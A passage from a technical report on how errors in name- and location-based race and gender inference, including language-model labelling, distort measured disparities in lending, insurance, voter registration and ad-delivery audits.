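Rare surnames cause a different problem because they are missing from the census table, which had no entry for the first author's surname on 774,381 of the papers. Scholars from abroad are more likely to have such surnames, and most of the Asian people who earned US doctorates in the 2010s were on temporary visas, compared with 11% of white recipients. Most BISG software fills the gap with the national racial mix, which would treat these authors as 5% Asian, while the estimated share among authors whose surnames were in the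 table was 24.5%.

The older first-name list came from mortgage records and was skewed toward White people. They made up 82.6% of the list but 66.1% of the census surname table, while Black people made up 4.2% of the list and 12.4% of the table.

The tools do worst on the smallest groups. In North Carolina, BIFSG correctly identified only 13.4% of the voters in the "other" category, and Argyle and Barber's version of BISG missed more than 99% of them in both states. The category has no common naming pattern because it combines unrelated groups. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) sampled 2,000 such voters in North Carolina, of whom 26% were American Indian, 14% were multiracial and the rest had ticked "other".

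Developers also lose Native American and multiracial people when they prepare their data. Kozlowski and colleagues removed American Indian and multiracial authors because they made up less than 3% of the total. Chalavadi and colleagues found that a coding error had silently dropped 81,042 Native American records from the Georgia data they used to train STRATA. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which health datasets that came with race already assigned misclassified more than 80% of the people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native.

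Language models can narrow some of these gaps. In Dasanaike's balanced Florida sample, BISG correctly identified 48.8% of Black voters and 48.5% of Asian voters, while Gemini 3 Flash identified 81.7% and 72.8%. But GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model given the same names, identified only 48.9% of Black voters but 90.6% of white voters, an imbalance similar to BISG's. Error rates for Black people therefore vary by model, and an analyst has to check them for each model.

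### Who gets misgendered

Tools that infer gender from first names have low error rates overall, so their failures are easy to overlook. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) surveyed 19,924 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals for *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*. They compared how respondents described themselves with the output of four gender tools and four race tools.

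Genderize, the most popular gender tool, was wrong for 4.6% of the authors and misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. It was wrong for 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. The R package gender had a slightly lower overall error rate of 4.4%, but all four tools had the same general pattern. Their error rates for Chinese women ranged from 43% to 76%, according to Pipal and colleagues.

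Genderize has only two gender labels, so it misgendered all 139 nonbinary respondents. It misgendered 57% of transgender respondents, but 92% of those it misgendered were also nonbinary. Its error rate for transgender men was 8%.

Gender errors for Chinese names come mostly from writing the names in the Latin alphabet. The man's name 张伟 and the woman's name 张薇 have different characters and tones, but English-language databases record both as "Wei Zhang". That spelling doesn't indicate gender, so more training data cannot recover it. Spanish first names, by contrast, usually still indicate gender in English text, and Genderize misgendered Hispanic scholars less often than most other groups.

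Pipal and colleagues measured how much information about gender remains in Chinese given names written in Latin letters. They took 10,000 such names from a database of about 30 million shareholders whose gender is on record, and deliberately included many ambiguous ones. A perfect tool would choose the more common gender for each name and be right for 79.7% of the people who have these names. Genderize labelled 79.3% of the names and picked the more common gender for 70.4% of those. For the most ambiguous names, every tool was right for between 50.9% and 52.0% of people, barely better than chance.

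On the names both tools labelled, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.7% and Genderize 80.9%, but Gemini declined to label most of the list. Confidence thresholds also leave some people unlabelled. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of Genderize and two other services, found that a threshold reduces errors among the people who get a label but disproportionately excludes people from Asian countries.

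The race tools in Lockhart and colleagues' survey misclassified different groups than the gender tools did. The best race tool, predictrace, misclassified 14% of authors, even though the researchers counted partly correct answers as correct. Its error rate was below 10% for white, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars, but between 55% and 80% for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars. Many Filipinos have Spanish surnames, and the census surname table has no Middle Eastern category. Chinese scholars are among those whose race the tools infer most accurately, but the gender tools misclassify Chinese women more often than most other groups.

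Error rates also vary within a racial group by parents' education, and the pattern differs between groups. Predictrace recognised Black scholars more often if a parent had a PhD than if neither parent went to college, but the reverse was true for Indian scholars. Correcting for each race's average error rate would therefore still leave comparisons by class wrong.

### Married women's surnames

Lockhart and colleagues found that, among people whose race predictrace misclassified, 15% of women had published under more than one surname, compared with 7% of men. The likely reason is that most American women who marry a man take his surname, and a surname tool then infers their race from it.

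In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) measured accuracy by race and gender among more than 38 million voters in the six Southern states whose voter files record race. BIFSG correctly classified 55.2% of Asian women and 64.8% of Asian men, and 79.0% of Hispanic women and 85.8% of Hispanic men. Its accuracy was about one percentage point lower for white women than for white men, and slightly higher for Black women than for Black men.

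To test whether surnames were the cause, Dasanaike used North Carolina voter files from 2005 to 2026, which show women's surnames before they changed them. He took women who now share a surname and an address with a man of another race and classified them under both their current and earlier surnames. With the current surname, BIFSG correctly classified 10.9% of the Hispanic women and 13.5% of the Asian women. With the earlier surname, it correctly classified 50.6% and 40.1%. For women whose partner was of the same race, the earlier surname gave no improvement.

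Women who have the surname of a partner of another race make up 13.1% of Asian women and 5.8% of Hispanic women in the six states. Leaving them out cuts the accuracy gap between men and women from 9.6 percentage points to 4.9 for Asian voters and from 6.8 to 4.0 for Hispanic voters. Marriage across racial lines therefore explains about half of the gap for Asian voters and less than half for Hispanic voters, and the study does not explain the rest.

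The misclassified women also differ from other women of their race. In the three states that record party, 35.4% of Asian women with a white partner who registered with a major party were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. When BIFSG labels the first group white, the women it still counts as Asian are more Democratic than Asian women as a whole. Dasanaike gives the resulting error in an estimate for the women of one race as:

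bias = [m(1 − m)(aₒ − aₘ) / (m·aₘ + (1 − m)·aₒ)] × δ

Here m is the share of the women who have the surname of a husband of another race. The tool gives these intermarried women an average probability aₘ of belonging to their own race, and it gives the other women of that race an average of aₒ. The last term, δ, is the other women's average outcome minus the intermarried women's. The denominator is the average probability across all women of the race. The formula follows from weighting each woman by her probability, which gives the intermarried women a share of m·aₘ divided by the denominator instead of their true share, m.

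If m is 0.13, as for Asian women, aₘ is 0.2, aₒ is 0.7 and δ is 16 percentage points, the bias is 0.13 × 0.87 × 0.5 / 0.635 × 16, or about 1.4 points. Dasanaike's figure for the bias in Asian women's Democratic share, from real data, is 1.6 points. The bias is zero if no woman takes such a surname, if the tool recognises these women as well as the others, or if the two sets of women do not differ in the outcome.

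The formula covers only the tool's errors on women of the race in question, not the women of other races it wrongly adds to the group, so the total error can be larger. Using BIRDiE, a statistical method designed to correct estimates for proxy error, Dasanaike found a 9.4-point gap in Democratic registration between Asian women and men. Based on the voters' own answers, the gap was 5.2 points.

The bias is largest where a group is small, because its members more often marry outside it. Dasanaike combined the formula with census data on marriage to predict the error for each state. The predicted error in Asian women's Democratic share is 3.0 to 4.1 points in Montana, Wyoming, Maine and West Virginia, but 0.9 in California and 0.7 in New York. Surveys include very few Asian women in the first four states, so analysts depend most on inferred race where it is least reliable.

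In Lebanon, the same kind of error arises from where women are registered to vote. A woman keeps her surname when she marries, but the state moves her voter registration to her husband's home locality. A tool that combined names with localities identified the religious sect of 88.6% of women registered under their own sect, but only 29.4% of those registered under another. Using names alone identified 52.0% of the second group.

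### Faces

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known test of face classifiers. It evaluated three companies' gender classifiers on photographs of African and European members of parliament, grouped by skin tone and gender. The classifiers were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Before this study, companies mostly reported a single accuracy figure, which hid the difference.

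Those figures describe products from 2017. A 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had sharply cut their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The improvement seems to have come where outsiders had published the failures, so untested classifiers may be no better.

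Recent evidence suggests that photographs help in inferring race less than one might expect. Lee and Velez (2025) compared several methods on US local officials whose race had been verified. Their best method, which combined photographs with names, was right for 88.8% of officials, compared with 84.5% for BISG. Dasanaike gave Gemini 3 Flash only the names and cities of 1,000 officials from the same data, and it was right for 90.4%. About 65% of the officials were white, which raises every method's score, and the overall figures do not show which groups each method misclassified.

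### What counts as a correct label

Most of the error rates above treat people's own answers as the truth, but those answers can change. Kozlowski and colleagues cite research showing that 6.1% of the US population changed the race or ethnicity they reported between the 2000 and 2010 censuses.

Official records also disagree with one another. The Office for National Statistics (2021), the UK's statistics agency, compared people's ethnicity in government records with their answers in the 2011 Census. They matched for 90.7% of hospital records and 92.4% of school records, with large differences between ethnic groups. Of the people with a stated ethnicity in the government data, 9.9% had more than one on file. A tool that reproduced everyone's census answer would therefore still be marked wrong for about one in eleven people when tested against hospital records.

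In other records, someone other than the person described chose the label. Officials often enter the race listed in US court, police and prison records, and operational concerns limit corrections, according to *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024). The labels in FairFace come from strangers looking at photographs, and Kozlowski and colleagues' check of 300 authors also relied on observers.

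Lockhart and colleagues object to judging tools against human guesses, because agreement between the two does not show that either is right about the person. For example, if a tool and an observer make the same wrong guess about someone who chose an androgynous name to avoid being assigned a gender, the test may count that as a success. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a paper on the use of names in language-processing research, treats linking names to demographic groups as a problem of validity as well as ethics. Three of its authors are transgender and have names that the usual tools probably cannot interpret.

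The correct label depends on the research question. Lockhart and colleagues recommend inferring race from names when the suspected discrimination also works through names. Their example is a study of whether journals treat authors with East Asian names worse than authors with British ones. An editor who has never met the author reacts to the name, so the name-based label is the right one even if the author would describe themselves differently. But a researcher who wants to know how many Black economists there are needs economists' self-reported race.

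Car dealers who meet customers in person see their faces, so the discrimination alleged against Ally would have depended on how dealers perceived their customers' race. A Black borrower with a common surname who lives in a wealthy white suburb looks Black to the dealer and reports being Black, yet BISG labels that borrower white. Perceived and self-reported race differ more often for multiracial people, and for Hispanic people whom strangers see as white or Black.

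Broad categories can also hide errors. A tool that labels both Chinese and Indian scholars "Asian" is correct about both, but its labels cannot reveal a problem that affects only one of the two groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* gives an example from Scotland, where poor ethnicity data in health records masked a 68% higher risk from Covid-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers.

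## How inference errors distort measured disparities

Chen and colleagues worked out how far inferred race can distort estimates of demographic disparity, the difference between two groups' approval rates. They found that the usual method of turning the inferences into an estimate, thresholding, and an alternative, weighting, can err in opposite directions on the same data.

### Thresholding and weighting

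Both methods start from P(u | Z), the probability that a person belongs to group u given the information Z that the proxy uses, such as surname and address. BISG, for example, produces such probabilities. Group A is the advantaged group and group B the disadvantaged one.

The thresholded estimator uses hard labels. It labels a person A if P(A | Z) is above a threshold q of at least one half, labels them B if P(B | Z) is above q, and excludes everyone else. It estimates the gap as the approval rate of people labelled A minus that of people labelled B.

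The weighted estimator keeps everyone. A person with a 70% probability of being in group A counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. The estimated approval rate of group u is

μ̂(u) = Σᵢ P(u | Zᵢ) Yᵢ / Σᵢ P(u | Zᵢ)

where Yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved person i and 0 if not. The estimated gap is μ̂(A) − μ̂(B).

### Two invented lenders

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a town that has a rich neighbourhood and a poor one, each with 100 loan applicants. In the rich neighbourhood, 70 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B, and in the poor one the numbers are reversed. An analyst who knows only where people live and uses a threshold of 50% labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B.

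| Lender | Approved in rich area: A | Approved in rich area: B | Approved in poor area: A | Approved in poor area: B | True gap | Thresholded gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Second | 70% | 80% | 20% | 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |

The first lender approves every rich applicant and no poor one, whatever their group. It approves 70 of the 100 people in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. Thresholding compares the whole rich neighbourhood with the whole poor one, so it measures a gap of 100 percentage points. Weighting gives the correct rates of 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70% for group A and 30% for group B.

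The second lender favours group B at each income level, but group B is poorer, so its overall approval rate is lower, at 45% against 55% for group A. Thresholding compares the approval rates in the rich and poor neighbourhoods, 73% and 27%, which gives a gap of 46 points instead of 10. Weighting estimates 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27% = 59.2% for group A and 40.8% for group B, a gap of 18.4 points.

### Where the errors come from

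In large samples, and with accurate probabilities, the error of the weighted estimator for group u is

μ̂(u) − μ(u) = −E[Cov(Iᵤ, Y | Z)] / P(u)

Here Iᵤ is 1 for members of group u and 0 for everyone else, and P(u) is the group's share of the population. The covariance is positive if, among people with the same value of the proxy Z, members of group u do better on average than the rest. The formula averages this covariance over all values of Z.

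We can check this with the second lender. In the rich neighbourhood the covariance for group A is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.80) = −0.021, and in the poor one it is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.021. Dividing the average by group A's share, 0.5, and changing the sign gives an error of +4.2 points, which is the difference between 59.2% and 55%. The error for group B is −4.2 points, so the measured gap is 8.4 points too large.

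Weighting is therefore accurate only if the outcome is unrelated to group membership among people with the same Z. This condition holds by design when an algorithm makes the decision and the proxy includes all of the algorithm's inputs. It rarely holds for loans. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* calls the assumption unsound in most fair-lending work, because Black and white applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood still differ in their finances. In a test built on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the weighted estimate of the ratio of Black to white approval rates was typically off by 10.6 percentage points.

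Chen and colleagues also give a formula for the thresholded estimator. Its three terms reduce to two, which depend on the recall and precision of the labels:

error in group u's rate = (1 − precision) × (W − C) − (1 − recall) × (M − C)

C is the approval rate of people correctly labelled u, W is the rate of those wrongly labelled u, and M is the rate of the members of u whom the labels miss, including those who get no label. For group A in the first example, precision and recall are both 70%. The people wrongly labelled A are the rich members of group B, whom the lender approves as often as the correctly labelled members of A, so the first term is zero. The missed members of A are poor, and the lender rejects them all, so the second term adds 0.3 × 100 = 30 points. That raises group A's measured approval rate to 100%, from a true rate of 70%.

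The first term reflects differences between groups within the same kind of neighbourhood, and the second reflects differences between neighbourhoods within the same group. If a group's approval rate depends strongly on where its members live, thresholding exaggerates the difference between the groups because it keeps the members who live among their own group.

### Seventeen million mortgage applications

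To see which term matters more in practice, Chen and colleagues used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. The public file leaves out surnames, so the proxy was the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract. This is a weaker proxy than BISG, so the size of the errors may be different with BISG.

Thresholding underestimated the approval rates of Black and Hispanic applicants and got the white rate about right, so it overstated both gaps. Weighting, applied to the same applicants and probabilities, understated them.

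Thresholding overstated the gaps because Black and Hispanic applicants in mostly Black or Hispanic tracts were less likely to get a loan than those elsewhere. Weighting understated the gaps because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. When neighbours have the same estimated probabilities of belonging to each group, weighting counts some of the white applicants' approvals as the minority group's.

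Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement grew. At 50%, the labels include more white people who live in mostly minority areas and do better than their neighbours, which shrinks the measured gap and offsets part of the exaggeration. The two errors happened to cancel more fully at 50% in this dataset, but a low threshold is not safer in general, because an analyst without true race data cannot know which threshold would make them cancel elsewhere.

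For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, by contrast, thresholding could overstate or understate the gap with white applicants, and weighting understated it only slightly. These applicants more often live in racially mixed areas, and their incomes are closer to those of white applicants, so location matters less.

### Inferred race in a regression

Regulators often use regressions instead of simple averages, because a regression can compare borrowers of the same age or credit score. Xin and colleagues derived how a regression's estimates change when the analyst replaces true race with hard labels.

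Let X be a table with one row per person and one column per group, with a 1 in the column of the person's true group and 0 elsewhere. The outcome is y = Xβ + ε, where β lists the average outcome of each group and ε is everything else. The analyst has only X̃, the same table filled in with inferred labels. Ordinary least squares then gives

β̃ = (X̃ᵀX̃)⁻¹X̃ᵀy = (X̃ᵀX̃)⁻¹X̃ᵀXβ + (X̃ᵀX̃)⁻¹X̃ᵀε

X̃ᵀX̃ contains only the number of people with each label, and X̃ᵀX is the confusion matrix. For label j, the first part of the result is therefore

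Σₖ (number of people truly in group k but labelled j / number of people labelled j) × βₖ

The coefficient on "labelled Black" is an average of the true averages for each racial group, weighted by how many people from each group received that label. In the North Carolina voter data, for example, white people's outcomes have more than a fifth of the weight in the "Black" coefficient.

When there are only two groups, labelling errors unrelated to the outcome shrink the measured gap to the true gap times (precision for A + precision for B − 1). For the 1,000 loan applicants in this report's first table, the labels have a precision of 90.5% for group A and 75% for group B. If the mislabelled people were typical of their own groups, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 13.1.

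With more than two groups, Xin and colleagues prove that mixing must reduce the variation between groups if the errors balance, for instance if as many Black people are labelled white as white people are labelled Black. They describe the errors in their data as comparatively balanced, but the software labelled far more Black voters white than white voters Black.

### The insurance test

The ε term in the equation would average out to zero if the labelling errors were unrelated to ε. Xin and colleagues tested this with car insurance prices. From a comparison website, they collected average monthly quotes for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord in the same 100 North Carolina ZIP codes as their voter data. They then gave each voter the quote for their ZIP code, age group and gender.

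The table shows how many more dollars per month each group would pay than white voters. The "mixing alone" column compares the labelled groups after replacing each voter's quote with the average for that voter's reported race, which leaves only the first term of the equation. The controls are age, gender, and the ZIP code's median income, poverty rate and unemployment rate.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race | Reported race, with controls | Inferred race, with controls |
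|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

The mixture formula reproduces the $1.71 gap exactly. Weighting the reported-race gaps by the true racial make-up of the people labelled Black puts their average $2.08 above that of white voters. The average for people labelled white is $0.37 above that of white voters, because many people with that label are Black. The difference between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71.

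Yet the gap measured with inferred race was $3.42, twice what mixing alone would produce and 29% above the true figure. This happened because prices and labelling errors both follow geography. Quotes were higher in heavily Black areas, where the software is more likely to label people Black. White voters mislabelled as Black therefore tended to have higher quotes than other white voters, and Black voters mislabelled as white tended to have lower quotes than other Black voters. Together, these differences widened the measured gap by more than mixing shrank it.

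After controlling for local income, poverty and unemployment, the measured Black–white gap was still 31% too large, and the labelling errors that racial composition could not explain were still correlated with prices.

This dataset resembles the first invented lender, because the quotes can differ by race only through ZIP code, age and gender. Real insurers also base prices on credit history and driving records, which can differ between neighbours, so inferred race might overstate the disparity less, or even understate it. Colorado's draft rule for life insurers relies on regressions on inferred race, and it would apply the same test whether the error overstates or understates the disparity.

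### Party and age gaps among voters

Pipal and colleagues tested how well several tools measure gaps that are already known. They sampled 19,998 North Carolina voters, with about equal numbers of white, Black and Hispanic voters and smaller numbers of Asian voters and voters of other races. The voter file also records each person's party and year of birth. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. White voters were 4.3 years older on average.

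The researchers then measured both gaps using race inferred by tools including BISG with different levels of geographic detail, the neural network pyethnicity, and the language models Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) and Qwen 2.5 7B (a small open-weight model). The last row uses BIRDiE, which estimates race and the outcome together.

| Method | Gap in Democratic registration (points) | Gap in age (years) |
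|---|---|---|
| **Reported race** | 52.9 | 4.3 |
| Hard labels: BISG, surname only | 19.5 | 1.2 |
| Hard labels: BISG, census tract | 28.9 | 1.6 |
| Hard labels: pyethnicity | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Hard labels: Qwen | 18.5 | 4.8 |
| Hard labels: Gemini | 25.8 | 5.7 |
| Hard labels: Claude Haiku | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| Weighting: BISG, surname only | 10.3 | 0.5 |
| Weighting: BISG, census tract | 22.2 | 1.0 |
| Weighting: pyethnicity | 20.6 | 3.3 |
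| BIRDiE on county-level BISG | 54.1 | 4.9 |

Hard labels understated the registration gap by 36% to 65%, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%. This understatement is consistent with the formulas. A Black voter named Smith is much more likely to be a Democrat than a white voter named Smith in the same tract, but the proxy gives both voters the same race probabilities. Weighting therefore divides each voter's registration between the two groups, and hard labels put many voters in the wrong group.

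A method can estimate a group's size accurately and still mismeasure a disparity. Black voters made up 25% of the sample, and weighting with pyethnicity's probabilities came within 0.3 points of that share, but the same probabilities missed 61% of the registration gap. The probabilities only need to add up correctly to give an accurate count, whereas the gap estimate also depends on which people contribute to each group's average.

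More accurate labels for individuals did little to improve the disparity estimate. Pipal and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine the language models' answers with BISG probabilities, which raised the share of voters classified correctly from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%. But estimates weighted by the combined probabilities still missed about half of the registration gap.

### Missing labels

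Claude Haiku gave the most accurate estimate of the registration gap among the hard-label methods, but its estimate of the age gap was the worst, at 10.3 years instead of 4.3. The error in the age gap came from the voters it did not label.

Haiku labelled only 50.5% of the white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. It refused for 21% and answered "Unknown" for 29%. It was right for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, compared with pyethnicity's 78.5% for all voters, but its accuracy was higher because it skipped the hard names. On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right for 90.0%, and on the half of voters for whom its confidence was highest, it was right for 94.1%.

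Skipping names can bias an estimate when the skipped people are not typical of their group. Haiku left 75% of Black voters without a label, and the Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" averaged 55.0 years old, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. The ones it labelled were therefore younger, which made Black voters look younger than they are. Pipal and colleagues suggest that younger Black voters more often have distinctive first names, but they cannot confirm this with their data.

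They separated the two sources of error by computing the age gap from reported race, using only the voters whom Haiku had labelled. Even with every label correct, the gap was 4.4 years too large. Wrong labels added the other 1.6 years. Adjusting for the racial mix of the labelled voters would not fix the 4.4-year error, because that bias arises within each racial group.

Using pyethnicity's label wherever Haiku gave none brought the estimated age gap to 4.2 years, almost exactly right. It also made the estimate of the registration gap less accurate, lowering it from 33.8 points to 26.7. Filling in the missing labels removes the bias from leaving people out but adds more wrong labels.

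How often Haiku gave a label also depended on the request. Adding the voter's county cut the share it labelled to 31.1%, and in a small trial it refused to label 99% of names under one wording. All three language models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer versions may refuse more or less often. The error sizes were measured in one state and for two outcomes. But the registration result held when Pipal and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the state's electorate.

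### Audits of ad delivery

Outside auditors of online advertising have less information than lenders do. Advertising platforms tell them how many people saw an ad but not who those people were, so the auditors cannot use methods that weight individuals by probability.

The standard audit runs two ads at the same time to the same audience. One might be for a job that the auditor suspects the platform will steer towards white users, and the other is neutral. If the share of viewers who are Black differs between the two ads, the platform's algorithm is the likely cause, because market prices and the mix of users online affect both ads equally. Audits of this kind helped bring about a US government lawsuit against Meta, which the company settled in 2022 by agreeing to reduce bias in the delivery of ads for housing, jobs and credit. Meta uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of the people who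 see these ads.

To run such an audit, the auditor needs an audience that is half Black and half white. This is easy in the few states whose voter files record race, but elsewhere the auditor has to infer race. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) show how inference errors change the measured skew, D = s₂ − s₁, where s₁ is the Black share of the first ad's viewers and s₂ is the Black share of the neutral ad's viewers.

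In their model the platform shows the neutral ad to a fraction R of everyone. It shows the other ad to a fraction R × S of Black users and R × (2 − S) of white users, so S = 1 means no skew and S below 1 means that Black users see the ad less often. They proved two results:

- If the platform does not skew delivery, the measured skew is zero however bad the labels are, because the errors affect both ads equally.
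- If it does skew delivery, the measured skew is always smaller than the true one.

An audit with inferred race can thus miss a real skew, but on average it will not show one that doesn't exist. The measured skew can be much smaller than the real one. When Imana and colleagues applied BISG with a 50% threshold to a sample of North Carolina voters, 47% of the people labelled Black were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of the people labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups.

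Suppose that R is 10% and S is 0.87, so the platform shows the first ad to 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of white users. With true race, the Black share of viewers would be 43.5% for that ad and 50% for the neutral one, a skew of 6.5 points. With race inferred at these error rates, and users of other races treated like white users, the measured skew is only 2.2 points. In a campaign where 6.5% of an audience of 30,000 see each ad, a skew must exceed about 2.6 points to be statistically significant, so the auditor would find the skew with true race but miss it with inferred race.

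Imana and colleagues propose using the error rates to correct the audit. The auditor measures them on people whose race is known, solves for R and S from the viewer counts that the platform reports, and uses the result to estimate how many viewers were truly Black or white. In simulations, the corrected audit detected skews that the uncorrected one missed, mainly where the audience or the skew was small. Error rates vary from place to place, so the auditor has to measure them on people similar to the ad's audience.

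The guarantee against false alarms depends on the platform responding to users' true race. Imana and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that Meta's delivery decisions draw on rich data about behaviour, which is probably closer to true race than to BISG's guess. If a platform instead steered ads by neighbourhood, the mortgage results suggest that labels based partly on neighbourhood could exaggerate the skew.

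### What decides the direction of the error

Studies of lending have reached opposite conclusions about BISG, and the car-finance industry relied on those that found overestimates. For *Fair Lending*, a report commissioned by the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' trade group, Baines and Courchane (2014) tested BISG on about 292,000 mortgage applications. With a 50% threshold, BISG identified 48.2% of the Black applicants, and 43.6% of the people it labelled Black were not Black. With an 80% threshold, it identified only 24.2% of the Black applicants, and 22.4% of the people it labelled Black were not. Baines and Courchane concluded that such errors probably lead regulators to overstate disparities and the harm to consumers.

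High error rates do not by themselves imply an overstated disparity, since random errors of this size would shrink a gap. Baines and Courchane made a better argument, based on who buys cars. BISG uses census figures for the whole population, but in 2012 Black households were 13.0% of all households and made only 6.0% of financed new-car purchases. BISG would therefore overestimate the number of Black new-car buyers. The argument does not work for used cars, where Black households made 14.4% of financed purchases.

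Xin and colleagues report that Yan Zhang's 2018 mortgage study also found that regressions using BISG-inferred race tend to overstate disparities. They note that Voicu, who introduced BIFSG, found that some mortgage regressions understated them, depending on how he used the proxies.

The clearest underestimate of a disparity comes from small-business loans. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied about 12,000 applicants on Lendio, an online loan marketplace, between 2017 and 2019. Lenders did not record race, so the researchers matched owners to their LinkedIn photographs, used a classifier to decide who was Black, and checked its output by hand. For government-backed loans whose borrowers had stated their race, the photo-based measure correlated at 0.87 with their answers.

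Lenders approved Black applicants 2.3 percentage points less often than others by the photo-based measure, a large gap given the average approval rate of 8.1%. The gap was 1.3 points by BISG, or 43% smaller. The way labels were assigned explains part of the difference from the earlier studies. Greenwald and colleagues assigned labels at random instead of using a threshold, so someone with a 30% probability of being Black had a 30% chance of the label. On average this gives the same answer as weighting, which also understated the mortgage gaps.

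The cause of the gap is the other part of the explanation. The table below includes the two invented lenders from above and a third, which approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B in both neighbourhoods. It also adds a third method, a regression on the probabilities themselves, which is how Zhang assumed the CFPB used BISG. The regression's coefficient is the change in the approval rate as the probability of being in group A goes from 0 to 1.

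| Lender | True gap | Hard labels | Weighting | Regression on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by neighbourhood income alone | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Decides by income but favours B | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | 115 |
| Decides by group alone | 20 | 8 | 3.2 | 20 |

When the outcome depends on where people live, hard labels exaggerate the gap, and the regression exaggerates it so much that the result is impossible. When the outcome depends on group membership itself, the regression is correct, while hard labels and weighting understate the gap. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* describes a simulation by Pace in which regressions on probabilities were likewise accurate when the simulated lender added a fee because of a borrower's race, but materially wrong when it added a fee based on the neighbourhood's median income.

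Real outcomes depend on both. Insurance quotes that vary by ZIP code are close to the first lender's decisions, and party registration is closer to the third's. Mortgage approval combines the two, which is why hard labels and weighting gave errors of opposite sign.

Greenwald and colleagues propose another reason for the underestimate they found. If a lender knows that regulators will check its approvals with BISG, it has an incentive to approve people BISG rates as likely to be Black, whether or not they are. This closes the measured gap while leaving much of the real one. In their data, banks and other conventional lenders looked better under BISG than under the photo-based measure, while online lenders, which face lighter regulation, tended to look worse. This pattern is consistent with lenders gaming the measure but does not prove it, because weighting understates a gap whenever lenders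 approve Black applicants less often than others with the same BISG score, even if no lender is gaming the measure.

In a simulation, having regulators check approvals with actual race instead of BISG increased lending to Black borrowers and moved loans towards richer and better-educated areas. BISG tends to miss Black borrowers in these areas, so checks based on it do not count loans to them as loans to Black borrowers.

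The same distinction matters in the dispute over car loans. In a later study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Lanning used surname-and-address proxies and CFPB data and found that Black borrowers paid higher interest rates on loans arranged through dealers. He attributed this to racial animus among dealers. AFSA's *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) replied that the finding conflicted with the industry's earlier research and that BISG can be flawed. If Lanning is right about the cause, a Black borrower pays more than a white neighbour with the same surname, and both hard labels and weighting would understate the gap. If dealers in some neighbourhoods charge everyone more, hard labels would overstate it. Neither side can establish whether the proxy overstates or understates the gap without first establishing why Black borrowers pay more.

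## How inference errors undermine algorithms that enforce fairness

Wrong labels can also cause an algorithm that enforces fairness to fail. The failure is hard to detect because an organisation without real group data has to check the result against the same labels.

### Equal rates across inferred groups

Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 from group a and 100 from group b, but does not know who belongs to which. Software sorts them into two inferred groups, A\* and B\*, and classifies 70% of each true group correctly. To treat the groups fairly, the lender approves half of each inferred group.

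| Inferred group | Members of a | Members of b | Approved from a | Approved from b | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A\* | 70 | 30 | 45 | 5 | 50% |
| B\* | 30 | 70 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 50% |

A check based on the labels finds no disparity, but the lender has approved 70% of group a and 30% of group b.

The gap arises inside the inferred groups. Within A\*, the lender approved 64% of the members of a and 17% of the members of b. If it had approved members of a and b at the same rate within each inferred group, the true rates would also have been equal. Weighted estimates of a disparity depend on the same condition, which rarely holds for loans.

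Equal rates across labels limit the true gap, but not by much. If two groups are the same size, the overall approval rate is 50%, and the labels are right for a share r of each group, the true gap can be up to 2(1 − r) in either direction. That is 60 percentage points for the labels above, and 20 points for labels that are right 90% of the time.

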